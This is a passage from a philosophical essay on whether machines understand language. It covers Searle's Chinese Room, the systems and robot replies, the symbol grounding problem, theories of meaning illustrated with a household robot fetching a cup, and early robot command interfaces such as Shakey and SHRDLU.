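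John McCarthy used Jekyll and Hyde to distinguish the man who has memorised the rules from the process he carries out by following them. Hyde is the man and Jekyll is the process. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thought that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding, which his short comment doesn't list. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1989) adds that computers do the same thing all the time, when one program, called an interpreter, runs another. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing anything about chess. McCarthy thought that one body with two minds sounds strange because people don't ordinarily carry out several independent mental processes at once.

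David Cole gives a reason to think of Jekyll as somebody other than Searle. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese how tall he is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. The answers won't be Searle's, because his memories and opinions play no part in them. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, using a different set of memories, and say in those answers that it knows no Chinese.

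Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in his original paper and replied that they aren't remotely alike, since the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle comes after another. But this describes what Hyde knows about the characters, and the disagreement is over whether Jekyll knows more. Searle also objected that if a program with inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, then his stomach understands things, because it too processes information at some level of description. The obvious reply is that stomachs don't answer questions about restaurants. Searle responds that the characters count as answers only for the people outside, who could also interpret his digestion as information if they wanted to.

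He later made a similar claim in *Scientific American*, writing that one person could interpret the characters as moves in a chess game and another as stock-market predictions. McCarthy replied in a letter that nobody could do this with a text of any length. If the character for "dog" means IBM in the first sentence, it has to mean IBM in every later sentence, and the new interpretation soon stops making sense.

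Codebreaking gives a rough idea of how much text this takes. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits of information, but McCarthy estimates that in written English it carries only about one. Each letter therefore removes about 3.7 bits of uncertainty about the key, so a message of about 24 letters (88 ÷ 3.7) will usually have only one solution. McCarthy puts the length at about 20 letters, and thinks that Chinese would need a few hundred characters at most.

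McCarthy is probably right that a long conversation in Chinese has only one sensible interpretation, but so does a Chinese novel, which doesn't understand anything. To defend Jekyll, he needs his further claim about the running system. He thinks that a scientist who could inspect its memory would find essentially only one set of beliefs and goals that accounted for its behaviour, and that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other. Dennett could accept this as grounds for treating Jekyll as a believer. Searle wouldn't, because he distinguishes the evidence for a mental state from the state itself.

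### What seems obvious

Searle relies on intuition in at least two places. One is his claim that it is "quite obvious" that he wouldn't understand the Chinese stories. Most of his critics accept this, although Hauser accuses him of inferring that he doesn't understand because he doesn't seem to himself to understand. The man in the room might understand Chinese unconsciously, but this seems a stretch, since he couldn't translate a single character.

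Searle is also slightly embarrassed to argue against the idea that a man together with bits of paper could understand Chinese, because he finds it so implausible. This intuition is much less secure. In a parody by Paul and Patricia Churchland, someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. Steven Pinker thinks Searle has slowed down the computations behind understanding in much the same way.

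Doing the household robot's computation by hand would be extremely slow. Suppose the robot's network has three billion parameters and each round of computation uses each of them only once. A person who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 95 years for a single round. The errand that takes the robot thirty seconds requires about sixty rounds, or 5,700 years of work by hand. Our sense of what that person would understand is probably not a good guide to what the robot understands.

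Tim Maudlin points out that slowness by itself doesn't prevent thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. So the argument from speed gives a reason to distrust Searle's intuition, but no reason to believe the opposite.

Cole tries to produce the opposite intuition by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and knows exactly what it is doing. The neurons would find it incredible that squirting chemicals at each other added up to someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. This is a good reason not to treat the man's ignorance as decisive. However, we already know that Cole understands English, and we have no independent knowledge of this kind about Jekyll. The two-minds reply therefore blocks Searle's proof without showing that anyone in the room understands Chinese.

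### Instructions that make things happen

In "Escaping from the Chinese Room" (1988), Margaret Boden points out that the man does understand the English rulebook. If he plays the part of a computer, his understanding of the rulebook should correspond to something in the computer, and she suggests that this is the machine's response to its programming language. Running a program makes a machine do things, so a program is more than a pattern of symbols. Boden thinks these built-in consequences give any program "a toehold in semantics", though the semantics is of a causal kind.

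In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Aaron Sloman had worked out a similar view, starting from the simplest instructions a computer carries out. Roughly, a symbol *S* denotes an action *A* to a machine *U* if *S* makes *U* do *A*. A pattern of bits that makes a processor copy a number means "copy" to that processor, whatever any person takes it to mean. A filing cabinet also contains symbols, but it doesn't do anything with them. Other bit patterns refer to places in the computer's memory, because they direct its activity there. Others stand for numbers, because the computer uses them to count its operations or the items in a list. Sloman thinks this is close to the core of a young child's understanding of number words, which the child memorises as a sequence and uses in certain counting activities.

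Sloman thinks that "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, and that it is pointless to ask which of them *real* understanding requires. An ordinary computer has only a few of them. It lacks desires of its own, so nothing it understands matters to it. A machine without desires could still be an "utterly slavish servant" if it had enough of the other abilities, Sloman says, but nobody should trust it to look after children.

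Searle does not allow even this much. He thinks people are speaking metaphorically when they say that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, because we naturally extend our own purposes to our tools. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and that his own German is worse than his French, but he says the computer's understanding is zero. On his view, an instruction physically causes a processor to take its next step, much as a key opens a lock without meaning "open" to it. He adds that a program, purely as a program, has no power except to produce its own next stage. The same program can run on a system of water pipes, or on Joseph Weizenbaum's computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

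David Chalmers parodies the idea that formal instructions can't produce anything with content. In his parody, recipes are purely formal and form isn't enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. This is an effective reply to anyone who forgets that a running program is a physical process, but it is less effective against Searle, who thinks that the ingredients matter. Someone who follows the recipe with slips of paper marked "flour" and "butter" won't get a cake. Searle similarly points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

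Sloman wonders whether understanding is more like calculation than like weather, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a calculation *is* a calculation. He also notes that a simulated tornado can't make us wet, but a robot can obey our commands and teach us things. For practical understanding, Sloman's comparison is better, because a robot that fetches the cup has really fetched it. Neither comparison helps much with semantic understanding, since we would first need to know whether meaning something is more like calculating or raining.

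Sloman's definition also has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose a fault makes a processor subtract whenever it receives the pattern for "add". According to the definition, the pattern now means "subtract" to that processor, and the processor has made no mistake. Kripke objected that dispositions can't separate what someone means from what she actually does, and the same applies here.

Sloman notices a related problem with a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and". If it stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or". Sloman suggests that "true" and "false" would begin to differ for the machine itself if it checked its stored statements and rejected those that failed, or if it had desires that its true beliefs helped it to satisfy. Both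 go well beyond executing instructions. Executing instructions gives a computer something that a filing cabinet lacks, but without any possibility of error, it seems better to call this a precursor of understanding than a small amount of it.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Whoever wrote the rulebook for the Chinese room presumably knew Chinese, but nobody wrote the rules that the household robot follows, because training produced the numbers in its network. Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the thought experiment gets much of its force from a picture of AI that was accurate in 1980. In that picture, somebody writes fixed rules for handling separate symbols, and the symbols are related only as the rules state.

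One of Kim's examples is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised these, but much later it began to get the other pairs right. When they examined the network, they found that it was in effect turning each number into a rotation. To add 68 and 57, it makes 68/113 of a turn and then another 57/113. This takes it once around the clock and 12/113 further, so the answer is 12. Nobody had programmed this method, and it wasn't in the training data.

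The example is relevant to the problem of plus and quus. Someone who had seen only the training pairs could suppose that the network had learned addition with strange exceptions for other pairs. An engineer who has found the rotations has good reason to expect correct answers for the remaining pairs, and to treat an occasional wrong one as a slip. But she still needs some standard for what the rotations ought to produce. She could ask what the programmer of an old-fashioned program meant by each line, but for a trained network she can ask only what its trainers wanted overall. If the trainers accidentally labelled a few beakers as cups, it is unclear whether a robot that brings a beaker when asked for a cup has made a mistake or learned what they taught it.

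Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that learned structure of this kind refutes Searle's argument. To illustrate how language models represent words, it maps animals by deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Real models place words in thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together. Searle's rulebook had no such map between incoming and outgoing characters.

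However, a person supplied the labels "deadly" and "fast". The man in the room could work out both distances from the coordinates without learning that they had to do with animals. Nonzero concedes that a critic could demand a direct connection between words and things, and points to models with cameras to provide one. This raises the separate question of whether sensors can supply meaning.

Searle also worded his argument to cover whatever formal principles anyone puts into a computer. He considered a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which nobody would have written as rules about Chinese. To run a modern network, the man would need a list of several billion numbers and instructions to multiply and add them. He would learn no more Chinese from this than from the original rulebook. So the second premise does not depend on whether the rules are written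 or learned.

It makes more difference to the systems reply. Searle said that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, but he was describing a rulebook that contained nothing else. If the ledger holds a structure that matches how restaurants, hamburgers and bills are related, Jekyll's knowledge could consist in that structure. Kim doesn't claim this, and points out that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

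Recent findings about such structure are mixed. Kim reports that Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared models trained separately on small molecules, inorganic materials and proteins, and found that their internal arrangements became more alike as the models improved. Kim takes results like this as a sign that the world constrains what networks learn. But Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that much of the apparent overall similarity between networks disappears after correcting for their size, although the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks.

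Philosophers have continued to defend both sides. According to Kim, Borg (2025) argues that a language model's sentences have genuine meaning because they belong to a practice in which words already have meanings. On this view, when the household robot's network produces the text "pick up the cup", the word "cup" refers to cups. The words on a drawer label also belong to such a practice. But Borg distinguishes such meaning from original intentionality, so it doesn't amount to semantic understanding as defined here.

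Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. If it does, computation alone would not produce it, whether people wrote the rules or a network learned them. This is close to Searle's view of the brain, but it concerns conscious understanding, so someone could accept it and still think that a robot's internal states mean something to the robot.

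A trained network at least acts without consulting rules, as Ryle thought any skilled agent must be able to do. But Ryle also distinguished skills from habits, partly because a skilled person notices her mistakes and learns from them. Suppose a robot's owner asks for a cup, the robot brings a beaker, and she tells it, "no, that's a beaker". If it puts the beaker back and doesn't bring her one the next time she asks for a cup, we have some reason to say that it treats "cup" as a word it can get wrong. If it brings the beaker again the next day, its behaviour fits the rule for using "cup" most of the time, but we have little reason to say that the rule guides it.

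## Whether sensors and motors supply meaning

The man in Searle's room handles Chinese characters about hamburgers but never sees a hamburger. The household robot has cameras and grippers, so when its owner asks for a cup, it may be able to see a real one and pick it up. Perhaps the man doesn't understand Chinese because he lacks this contact with the world, and a program's symbols would mean something if it ran in the right body.

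### A man inside the robot

Searle heard this argument at Yale and called it the *robot reply*. Its defenders asked him to imagine a computer operating a robot that has a television camera, arms and legs, and can walk about, hammer nails and eat. They thought that this robot, unlike a computer that only answers questions, would genuinely understand.

Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer, following the same kind of rules as before. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out make the motors move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the camera or intend to move an arm. Searle concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires either, and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

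Searle also pointed out that people who make the robot reply concede the point he set out to prove. If a program needs a camera and arms before it can understand anything, then running the program isn't enough by itself. But someone who is interested in robots rather than programs can agree with this and still think that a program with the right connections to cups understands "cup".

Jerry Fodor took roughly this position in a comment published with Searle's 1980 paper. He thought that symbols might get their meaning from causal links to things in the world, and that Searle had considered only one peculiar link, which runs through a man in a robot's head. If that link doesn't supply meaning, others still might. On this view, it doesn't matter that the man is unaware of the links. Most people have little idea how their eyes are connected to the rest of their brains, but their word "cup" still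 means cups.

Searle replied that we could link the symbol for egg foo yung to real egg foo yung however we liked and the man still wouldn't know what the symbol meant. He would have to be aware of the link, and then his awareness would supply the meaning. This argument has the same weakness as Searle's answer to the systems reply, because it is about what the man can interpret, while Fodor was talking about the robot. But Fodor still had to say which links are the right ones.

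### A can on the table

The Russian philosopher Vadim Vasilyev argued that the man inside would begin to learn Chinese after a few questions that required him to look at his surroundings. In *Can the Chinese Robot Think?*, Sepetyi describes Vasilyev's example. Someone puts a Coca-Cola can on the table in the room and asks in Chinese what is there. Nobody could have written the answer into the rulebook in advance, so the rulebook has to include an instruction to look. Another instruction might be to look out of the window and write one character if it is raining and another if it is sunny.

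Sepetyi objects that a computer never looks at anything in this way. In the computer's position, the man would write 235, 245 and 655 on a slip, pass it out of the room, and get back another with 123, 545, 36789 and 25 on it. He then uses the rules to find which characters to write. He can't tell whether the numbers came from a camera, a clock or a thermometer. Vasilyev thought that the robot's program must relate characters to what is in front of the camera, so anyone who knew the whole program would learn what the characters mean. Sepetyi replies that the program relates characters only to the contents of memory cells. Ordinary cause and effect connects those cells to the camera.

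With enough slips, though, the man could work out a lot. If the numbers were brightness values, he could shade in squares on graph paper until he recognised a picture of a can. Sepetyi accepts that such guesses are often possible, but says that guessing is extra work that isn't part of running the program, and that the guesser must already know what the objects are like. That seems right, and it means we can't learn much about the robot from either the man's ignorance or his guesses.

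Sepetyi admits that this argument covers only the computer and leaves open whether the computer and its camera together understand something. His second argument covers the whole system. He imagines two identical computers with identical cameras. One uses its camera for years while the other stays switched off, and then a programmer copies the contents of every memory cell from the first to the second. According to Sepetyi, the second understands nothing, since it has never had contact with the world. The first is now in exactly the same state, so it understands nothing either.

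This argument assumes that past contact with the world makes no difference to what a memory cell means, and some defenders of the robot reply deny that. They can also say that the second computer has a history of its own, because its memory has those contents only because the first computer saw cups. Engineers routinely train a network once and load the same numbers into many robots, and it would be strange if "cup" meant something only in the robots that took part in the training.

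### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast the dispute as a problem that might be solved. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. The *symbol grounding problem* is how a machine's symbols could mean anything in themselves if they are connected only to each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's. Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning, whether or not the machine understands anything, and he was hopeful about finding an answer.

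Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out the steps. When a robot sees a cup, its sensors first produce an *iconic representation*, which preserves the shape of the cup's projection on them. This lets the robot tell one view from another. The robot then discards most of the detail to form a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that distinguish cups from other things. Neither representation is a symbol, but the robot can attach the name "cup" to the category. Once it has several such names, it can learn others by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and can recognise the first one she sees.

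By this standard, the household robot is better placed than a language model, because it can both describe a cup and pick one out. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls a language model a "super-dictionary". It can describe a cup's distinguishing features at whatever length a reader needs, which helps a person whose words are already connected to the world. In his view, the model itself remains "completely ungrounded".

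*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that words might not need a direct link to perception. It reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text, images and sound organise what they learn in similar ways, and proposes that the explanation for this similarity would solve the grounding problem. The evidence looks weaker after Gröger and colleagues' correction for network size. Even a perfect match wouldn't be enough to ground words, because two maps of an imaginary island can match perfectly. The match would matter more if one network were already connected to cups, as a network with a camera might be, because the other could then be connected to cups through it.

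### Robots that make up their own words

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method for deciding which objects it applies to, such as a program that classifies camera images. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, already had grounded symbols in this sense. It could follow a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner, using a computer about as powerful as those now in hotel doorknobs.

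Steels thought Searle's criticism was partly fair, because Shakey's designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and programmed those meanings in. Training a robot on examples doesn't fully solve this, because people still choose the examples and supply the words. Steels therefore required robots to develop their own categories and attach their own symbols to them.

His evidence that they can do this came from language games. In a typical colour-guessing game, two artificial agents see the same few colour samples. One picks a sample and names it, making up a word if it has none, and the other guesses which sample it meant. If the guess is wrong, the first agent points to the right sample and both adjust their categories or words. They guess better over many rounds, although nobody tells them what any word means. Steels says people adjust in a similar way. If he asks for the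 wine and someone passes the vinegar, both learn that the bottles look alike.

The household robot would fail this test because it got the word "cup" from people. But a child also gets the word from people, who show her examples and correct her, and nobody concludes that it means nothing to her. Steels's experiments are better evidence that a machine can develop a working vocabulary without a teacher than that it must do so for its words to have meaning.

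In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) objects that Steels's robots only manipulate symbols, like the machines Searle attacked. He thinks Steels solved a different problem. Following David Chalmers's distinction between easy and hard problems of consciousness, Müller separates the easy problem of reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine from the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning at all. Steels has an answer to the easy problem, which corresponds roughly to practical understanding and which Müller considers the only urgent one. The hard problem combines semantic and conscious understanding, because Müller takes the experience of understanding to be part of understanding.

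Müller also asks for whom a correct guess in the game counts as a success, since the programmers chose the standard. He makes the same point against Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who wanted to explain how a machine could acquire meanings without presupposing any, either built in or supplied from outside. Floridi's example is a simple wall-following device. It has no goals, but its internal states correspond to its actions, and he treats these states as the beginnings of meaning. Müller replies that without goals nothing the device does can succeed or fail, so it is no closer to meaning than a sunflower turning towards the light. If it has goals, they were either built in or came from outside. Müller doesn't think goals are sufficient for meaning, because plants have them too. But he holds that it must be possible to use a meaningful symbol wrongly, which Sloman's definition didn't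 allow for.

### What would make a state mean "cup"

Engineers might find a state, C, in the household robot's network that becomes active when a cup is in view and helps guide the gripper to it. According to the simplest causal theory, C means "cup" because cups reliably cause it.

But things other than cups also activate C. If beakers do so in poor light, then by the same reasoning C means "cup or beaker in poor light", and the robot is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. How reliably C indicates a cup also depends on where the robot is. Suppose C becomes active for 95% of cups and 20% of beakers. In a kitchen with 900 cups and 100 beakers, that is 855 cups and 20 beakers, so cups cause about 98% of the activations. In a laboratory with 100 cups and 900 beakers, it is 95 cups and 180 beakers, so cups cause only about 35%. It would be odd if moving the robot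 from the kitchen to the laboratory stopped C from meaning "cup".

Fodor later proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right ones. On this view, beakers activate C only because cups do. If cups stopped activating it, beakers would stop too, but cups could go on activating it even if beakers did not. So C means "cup", and responding to a beaker is a mistake. This fits a person who takes a beaker for a cup in the dark. It less clearly fits a network, which might respond to both cups and beakers because of a shape they share, so that neither response depends on the other.

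Historical theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, appeal to what a state is *for*. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. Similarly, C could mean "cup" because training kept it for responding to cups. It would then mean "cup" in the laboratory as well, and the 180 responses to beakers would be mistakes however common they were. This gives Müller the standard of correctness he asked for. However, a state's history doesn't always settle what the state means. If every cup in the training images had a handle and nothing else did, C's response to cups and its response to handles would explain equally well why training kept it.

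If a power surge happened to fill a blank memory with exactly the right numbers, the robot would fetch cups perfectly, but these theories imply that C would still mean nothing, because it would have no history. Some philosophers accept this, while others think it refutes the theories. Trained networks have a history, so the case matters more for judging these theories than for describing any existing robot.

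Coelho Mollo and Millière apply ideas of this kind to neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers called vectors. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- *referential*, a connection between an internal state and what it is about;
- *sensorimotor*, a connection to perception and movement;
- *relational*, a connection to other words or representations;
- *communicative*, agreement between speakers about what they mean;
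- *epistemic*, a connection to a store of facts.

They argue that only the first is central to Harnad's problem. A network can have it through the right causal and historical relations to the world, and some language models may have these relations without a camera or a body. The most promising candidates are models trained further on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate false answers lower, training can favour internal states that help the model represent the world correctly, as well as states that help it predict the next word.

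Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that a camera is enough. A network can learn to match pictures with captions just by finding which patterns tend to occur together, and they think it might still lack referential grounding. This seems right, since adding a camera to the playback machine would change nothing if the machine didn't use the images. The case for grounding is stronger for the household robot, provided that training kept states like C because they helped it to reach cups. But Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that grounded states probably wouldn't be sufficient for understanding. Even if a theory explains why C refers to cups, a sceptic can still ask whether C means anything *for the robot*.

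### Numbers in, numbers out

The dispute revived in March 2026, when Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind published *The Abstraction Fallacy*, which argues that no computation could produce consciousness, even in a robot. Lerchner (2026) starts from the idea that computation isn't in a machine in the way its voltages are. A circuit may settle at around five volts by itself, but somebody, whom Lerchner calls the *mapmaker*, has to decide to count a range of voltages as the symbol 1. Much as Searle said of the Chinese characters, Lerchner says that the same voltages could stand for a melody or a series of share prices, and that the physics doesn't determine which. He reasons that since computation requires a mapmaker who already has experiences, it can't be what produces experience.

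Sensors and motors don't change this, in his view. He divides what a robot does into three stages:

1. A sensor turns light or heat into a voltage, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltage into a number.
2. The program turns these numbers into other numbers.
3. Motors turn the resulting numbers into movement.

The controller works entirely within the second stage. Lerchner uses the term *transduction fallacy* for the assumption that the second stage could produce a conscious subject because the first and third connect it to the world. He points out that a weather model fed live instrument data is still not the weather. He thinks the argument also applies to networks that convert camera images directly into motor commands, because their chips still compute with numbers in a format people designed.

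Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace this argument to Searle's answer to the robot reply. Searle's man is in the second stage and never comes into contact with what his symbols mean. Bishop and Nasuto go further than Lerchner in saying that turning physical forces into symbols severs the connection between the computation and the world. But the causal connection survives, because if someone moves the cup ten centimetres, the numbers change and the gripper goes to the new place. Our eyes also convert light into electrical signals, and the rest of the brain receives only those.

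Lerchner agrees that a body solves the *referential* part of the grounding problem, because it connects internal symbols to something outside them. So his argument allows C to refer to cups. He denies that the robot experiences anything, but this rules out semantic understanding only if meaning requires experience. He believes it does, since he holds that a group of similar data points isn't a concept of red unless an experience of red ties them together. But this is an additional premise, and his three stages don't support it. *Computation Enables Action*, a forum post, quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that making consciousness part of having a concept risks settling the question by definition.

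The same post argues that robots refute Lerchner because their computations have effects in the world, such as closing a gripper. This doesn't fully answer him, because he accepts that the chip's voltages move the gripper. He denies only that the *meaning* of the symbols has any effect, since a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the voltage stands for. A better reply is that a nerve cell also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. If this stops meanings from having effects in a chip, it is hard to see why it doesn't stop them in a brain. Lerchner would say that a person's concepts are physical states of a living, experiencing organism. But then the difference between chip and brain comes from his view of organisms, not from the fact that voltages drive the machine.

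Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, challenge the claim that computation depends on a mapmaker. They accept that one recorded sequence of voltages can stand for a melody or for share prices. But a working mechanism also has a structure that determines what it *would* do if something were different. Whether a high voltage opens the next gate doesn't depend on the convention of calling it "1". If switching off C stopped the gripper going to the cup, it would do so whether engineers had labelled C "cup", "teapot" or "17". Ma and Kanai propose that only properties that survive relabelling and show up when someone intervenes in the system could matter to consciousness. They don't claim that such properties are sufficient for it.

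Bishop and Nasuto object that theories like this still need somebody to choose which physical differences count as different states and where the system ends. That is true, but somebody also has to choose where a river ends, and that choice doesn't affect which fields the river floods. Ma and Kanai's distinction seems sound, and it undermines the inference from "people assign the labels" to "the computation exists only for people". It doesn't show that the state means "cup" to the robot, because a valve in a water pipe also controls the flow whatever anyone calls it.

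### Something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto's second argument is biological, and it bears more directly on what could make a state mean something *for the system*. They think things matter to an animal because it has to keep itself alive. It gets hungry, feels pain, and constantly rebuilds its own body. A robot's parts come from a factory, and its controller has no interest in continuing to exist. Bishop and Nasuto call such machines "tin-can robots", and think more sensors or a better program wouldn't help. A robot that returned to its charger whenever its battery ran low presumably wouldn't satisfy them either, because engineers decided the battery should matter.

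Bishop and Nasuto also describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, in which a culture of living rat neurons received signals from sensors and sent commands to the motors. The robot showed no evidence of understanding or of acting on its own initiative. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the culture also lacked the structure of a rat's brain and everything a rat learns as it grows up, and either lack could explain the result.

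Bishop and Nasuto's argument helps to explain why a robot might not care whether it finds the cup. It is less clear why a machine would have to maintain its own body before one of its states could mean "cup". Bacteria maintain themselves but understand no words, so self-maintenance isn't sufficient for understanding them. To show that it is necessary, Bishop and Nasuto need to explain how staying alive gives meaning to words that have little to do with staying alive, such as "teapot", which a person can understand without having any use for a teapot.

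### What would count as enough

A robot could meet some of these standards. To satisfy Harnad, it would have to sort cups from similar objects using its own senses, and then learn new words from descriptions made of words it already had. A historical theory requires evidence that training kept a state like C because it tracked cups. Engineers could look for this by removing cups from the training data and seeing whether the state still developed. Steels believes his agents already meet his standard. None of these results would show that the robot was conscious, and the theories behind the first two don't require it to be.

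Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness, but they would look for it in a machine that organises and maintains itself, which the household robot does not do. Lerchner also thinks a machine could be conscious if it had the right physical make-up, whatever program it ran. On either view, the builder of an ordinary robot would have to build a different kind of machine to make it conscious.

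Searle's standard is even harder to apply. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, and even irresistible, to believe that it had beliefs and desires. But he thought we should give up this belief once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We already know this about the household robot, so nothing it does could persuade him. He held that whether anything other than a brain has the causal powers he required is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. A chemist could test for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar produced. Searle didn't name anything comparable to measure in a robot, apart from the behaviour he had already ruled out as evidence. The only artificial machine he was sure could think was one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, including artificial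 neurons.

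## How robots turn commands into movements

Engineers built robots that obey commands while philosophers argued over what a robot would need to understand them. If a robot fetches the red cup whenever someone asks for it, its internal mechanism is enough for that task. This doesn't show that people do it the same way, or that the robot could handle other requests. How much such a robot demonstrates therefore depends on the range of commands it can carry out.

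This section follows the command "bring me the red cup" through four robot designs, dating from 1969 to 2026. Each design converts the words into another form before any motor moves, and the link between the word "cup" and real cups has a different source in each. We have reconstructed the details of the errand for the three older designs.

### Commands as logic

In *Talking with a Robot in English* (1969), Stephen Coles described an English interface for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The program analysed the grammar of a typed sentence, translated the sentence into a statement in formal logic, and got from that statement to primitive operations that programmers had stored in advance, such as rolling forward or turning. For the cup, the statement might be

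∃*x* (Cup(*x*) ∧ Red(*x*) ∧ At(*x*, owner)),

or "there is something that is a cup, is red, and is where the owner is". This is false when the owner types her command, and the robot needs a series of operations that will make it true. It might go to the kitchen, approach object 7, and push object 7 to the owner. (The SRI robot, which became famous as Shakey, had no arm.)

It is natural to call the statement the robot's goal, since it describes a situation that doesn't exist yet and the robot moves until it does. But a programmer decided what the symbol "Cup" applies to in the robot's model of its surroundings, and the program would run the same way if the symbol were "P17".

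Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, one of the programs Searle said his argument covered, moved a simulated arm among simulated blocks and did not control a real robot (*Understanding Natural Language*, 1972). It turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short program with five goals: find a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. "The red cup" would need only two goals, to find a cup and check that it is red. If there were two red cups, SHRDLU would print that it didn't know which one the user meant.

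It is even more tempting to describe SHRDLU in terms of goals than Coles's interface. To pick up a block with something on top of it, SHRDLU first set a subgoal of clearing the block, and it kept a record of such subgoals. When a user asked why it had done something and kept asking why, each answer gave the next goal up the chain, until SHRDLU answered that the user had asked it to.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against being misled by the names they gave parts of their programs. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone is still convinced. SHRDLU's "GOAL" instructions would work just as well under another name, but the chain of subgoals would remain. SHRDLU moved the upper block because it was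 in the way of the lower one, and would have left it alone otherwise.

Users could also teach SHRDLU new words. When a user typed that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, the program printed "I understand" and could then build one. A person can learn what a zebra is in a similar way, from horses and stripes, but SHRDLU's older words were linked only to entries in a list. Winograd had written that list, and the program had no camera to check whether it was right.

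Winograd came to doubt that this was understanding. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, gives an example in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and another answers that there is, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is correct by the dictionary definition of "water". Winograd and Flores thought that no set of definitions could fix in advance what the word means in every situation, because its meaning depends on what the speaker and the listener are doing. They also argued that people who use language make commitments they can be held to, and that a program can't do this.

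The first argument is good against definitions that a programmer writes in advance, because under any short definition of "cup", a robot could reasonably bring its owner a sports trophy. It is weaker against a system that learns from many examples of what people wanted when they asked for cups. The second argument applies equally to all four designs, because an owner with a complaint will take it to the manufacturer however reliably the robot fetches things.

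### Phrases matched with examples

By 2011, engineers could use examples in place of some definitions. For *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (2011), Tellex, Kollar and colleagues asked people online to write commands for a robotic forklift, such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck". They paired the commands with the robot's actions and trained a statistical model on the pairs. The model uses a command's grammar to divide it into phrases. It estimates how well each phrase fits a particular object, place or action, then multiplies these estimates to score a whole plan.

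Suppose a robot's owner says "bring me the red cup". In this example, with invented numbers, "the red cup" fits the red cup on the counter with a score of 0.9 and a red beaker beside it with a score of 0.5. "Bring me" fits a plan that ends at the owner with a score of 0.8 and one that ends at the sink with a score of 0.1. Carrying the cup to the owner scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, carrying the beaker to her scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and carrying the cup to the sink scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The robot therefore takes her the cup, or the beaker if somebody has already removed the cup.

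The intermediate form is therefore a table of scores linking phrases to things, and labelled data determines what "cup" means. Nobody has to define the difference between a cup and a beaker, since the model only needs enough examples of people calling one a cup and not the other. Programmers still choose which object features the model can use, and in this system the objects had tags such as "pallet" before the model matched words to them.

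The scores make it more natural to describe the robot as having beliefs than as having goals. An observer might say the robot is fairly sure that she meant the cup but thinks she could have meant the beaker. This description is better supported than it would be for SHRDLU, because the scores change with the evidence and affect what the robot does.

### What is useful and what is possible

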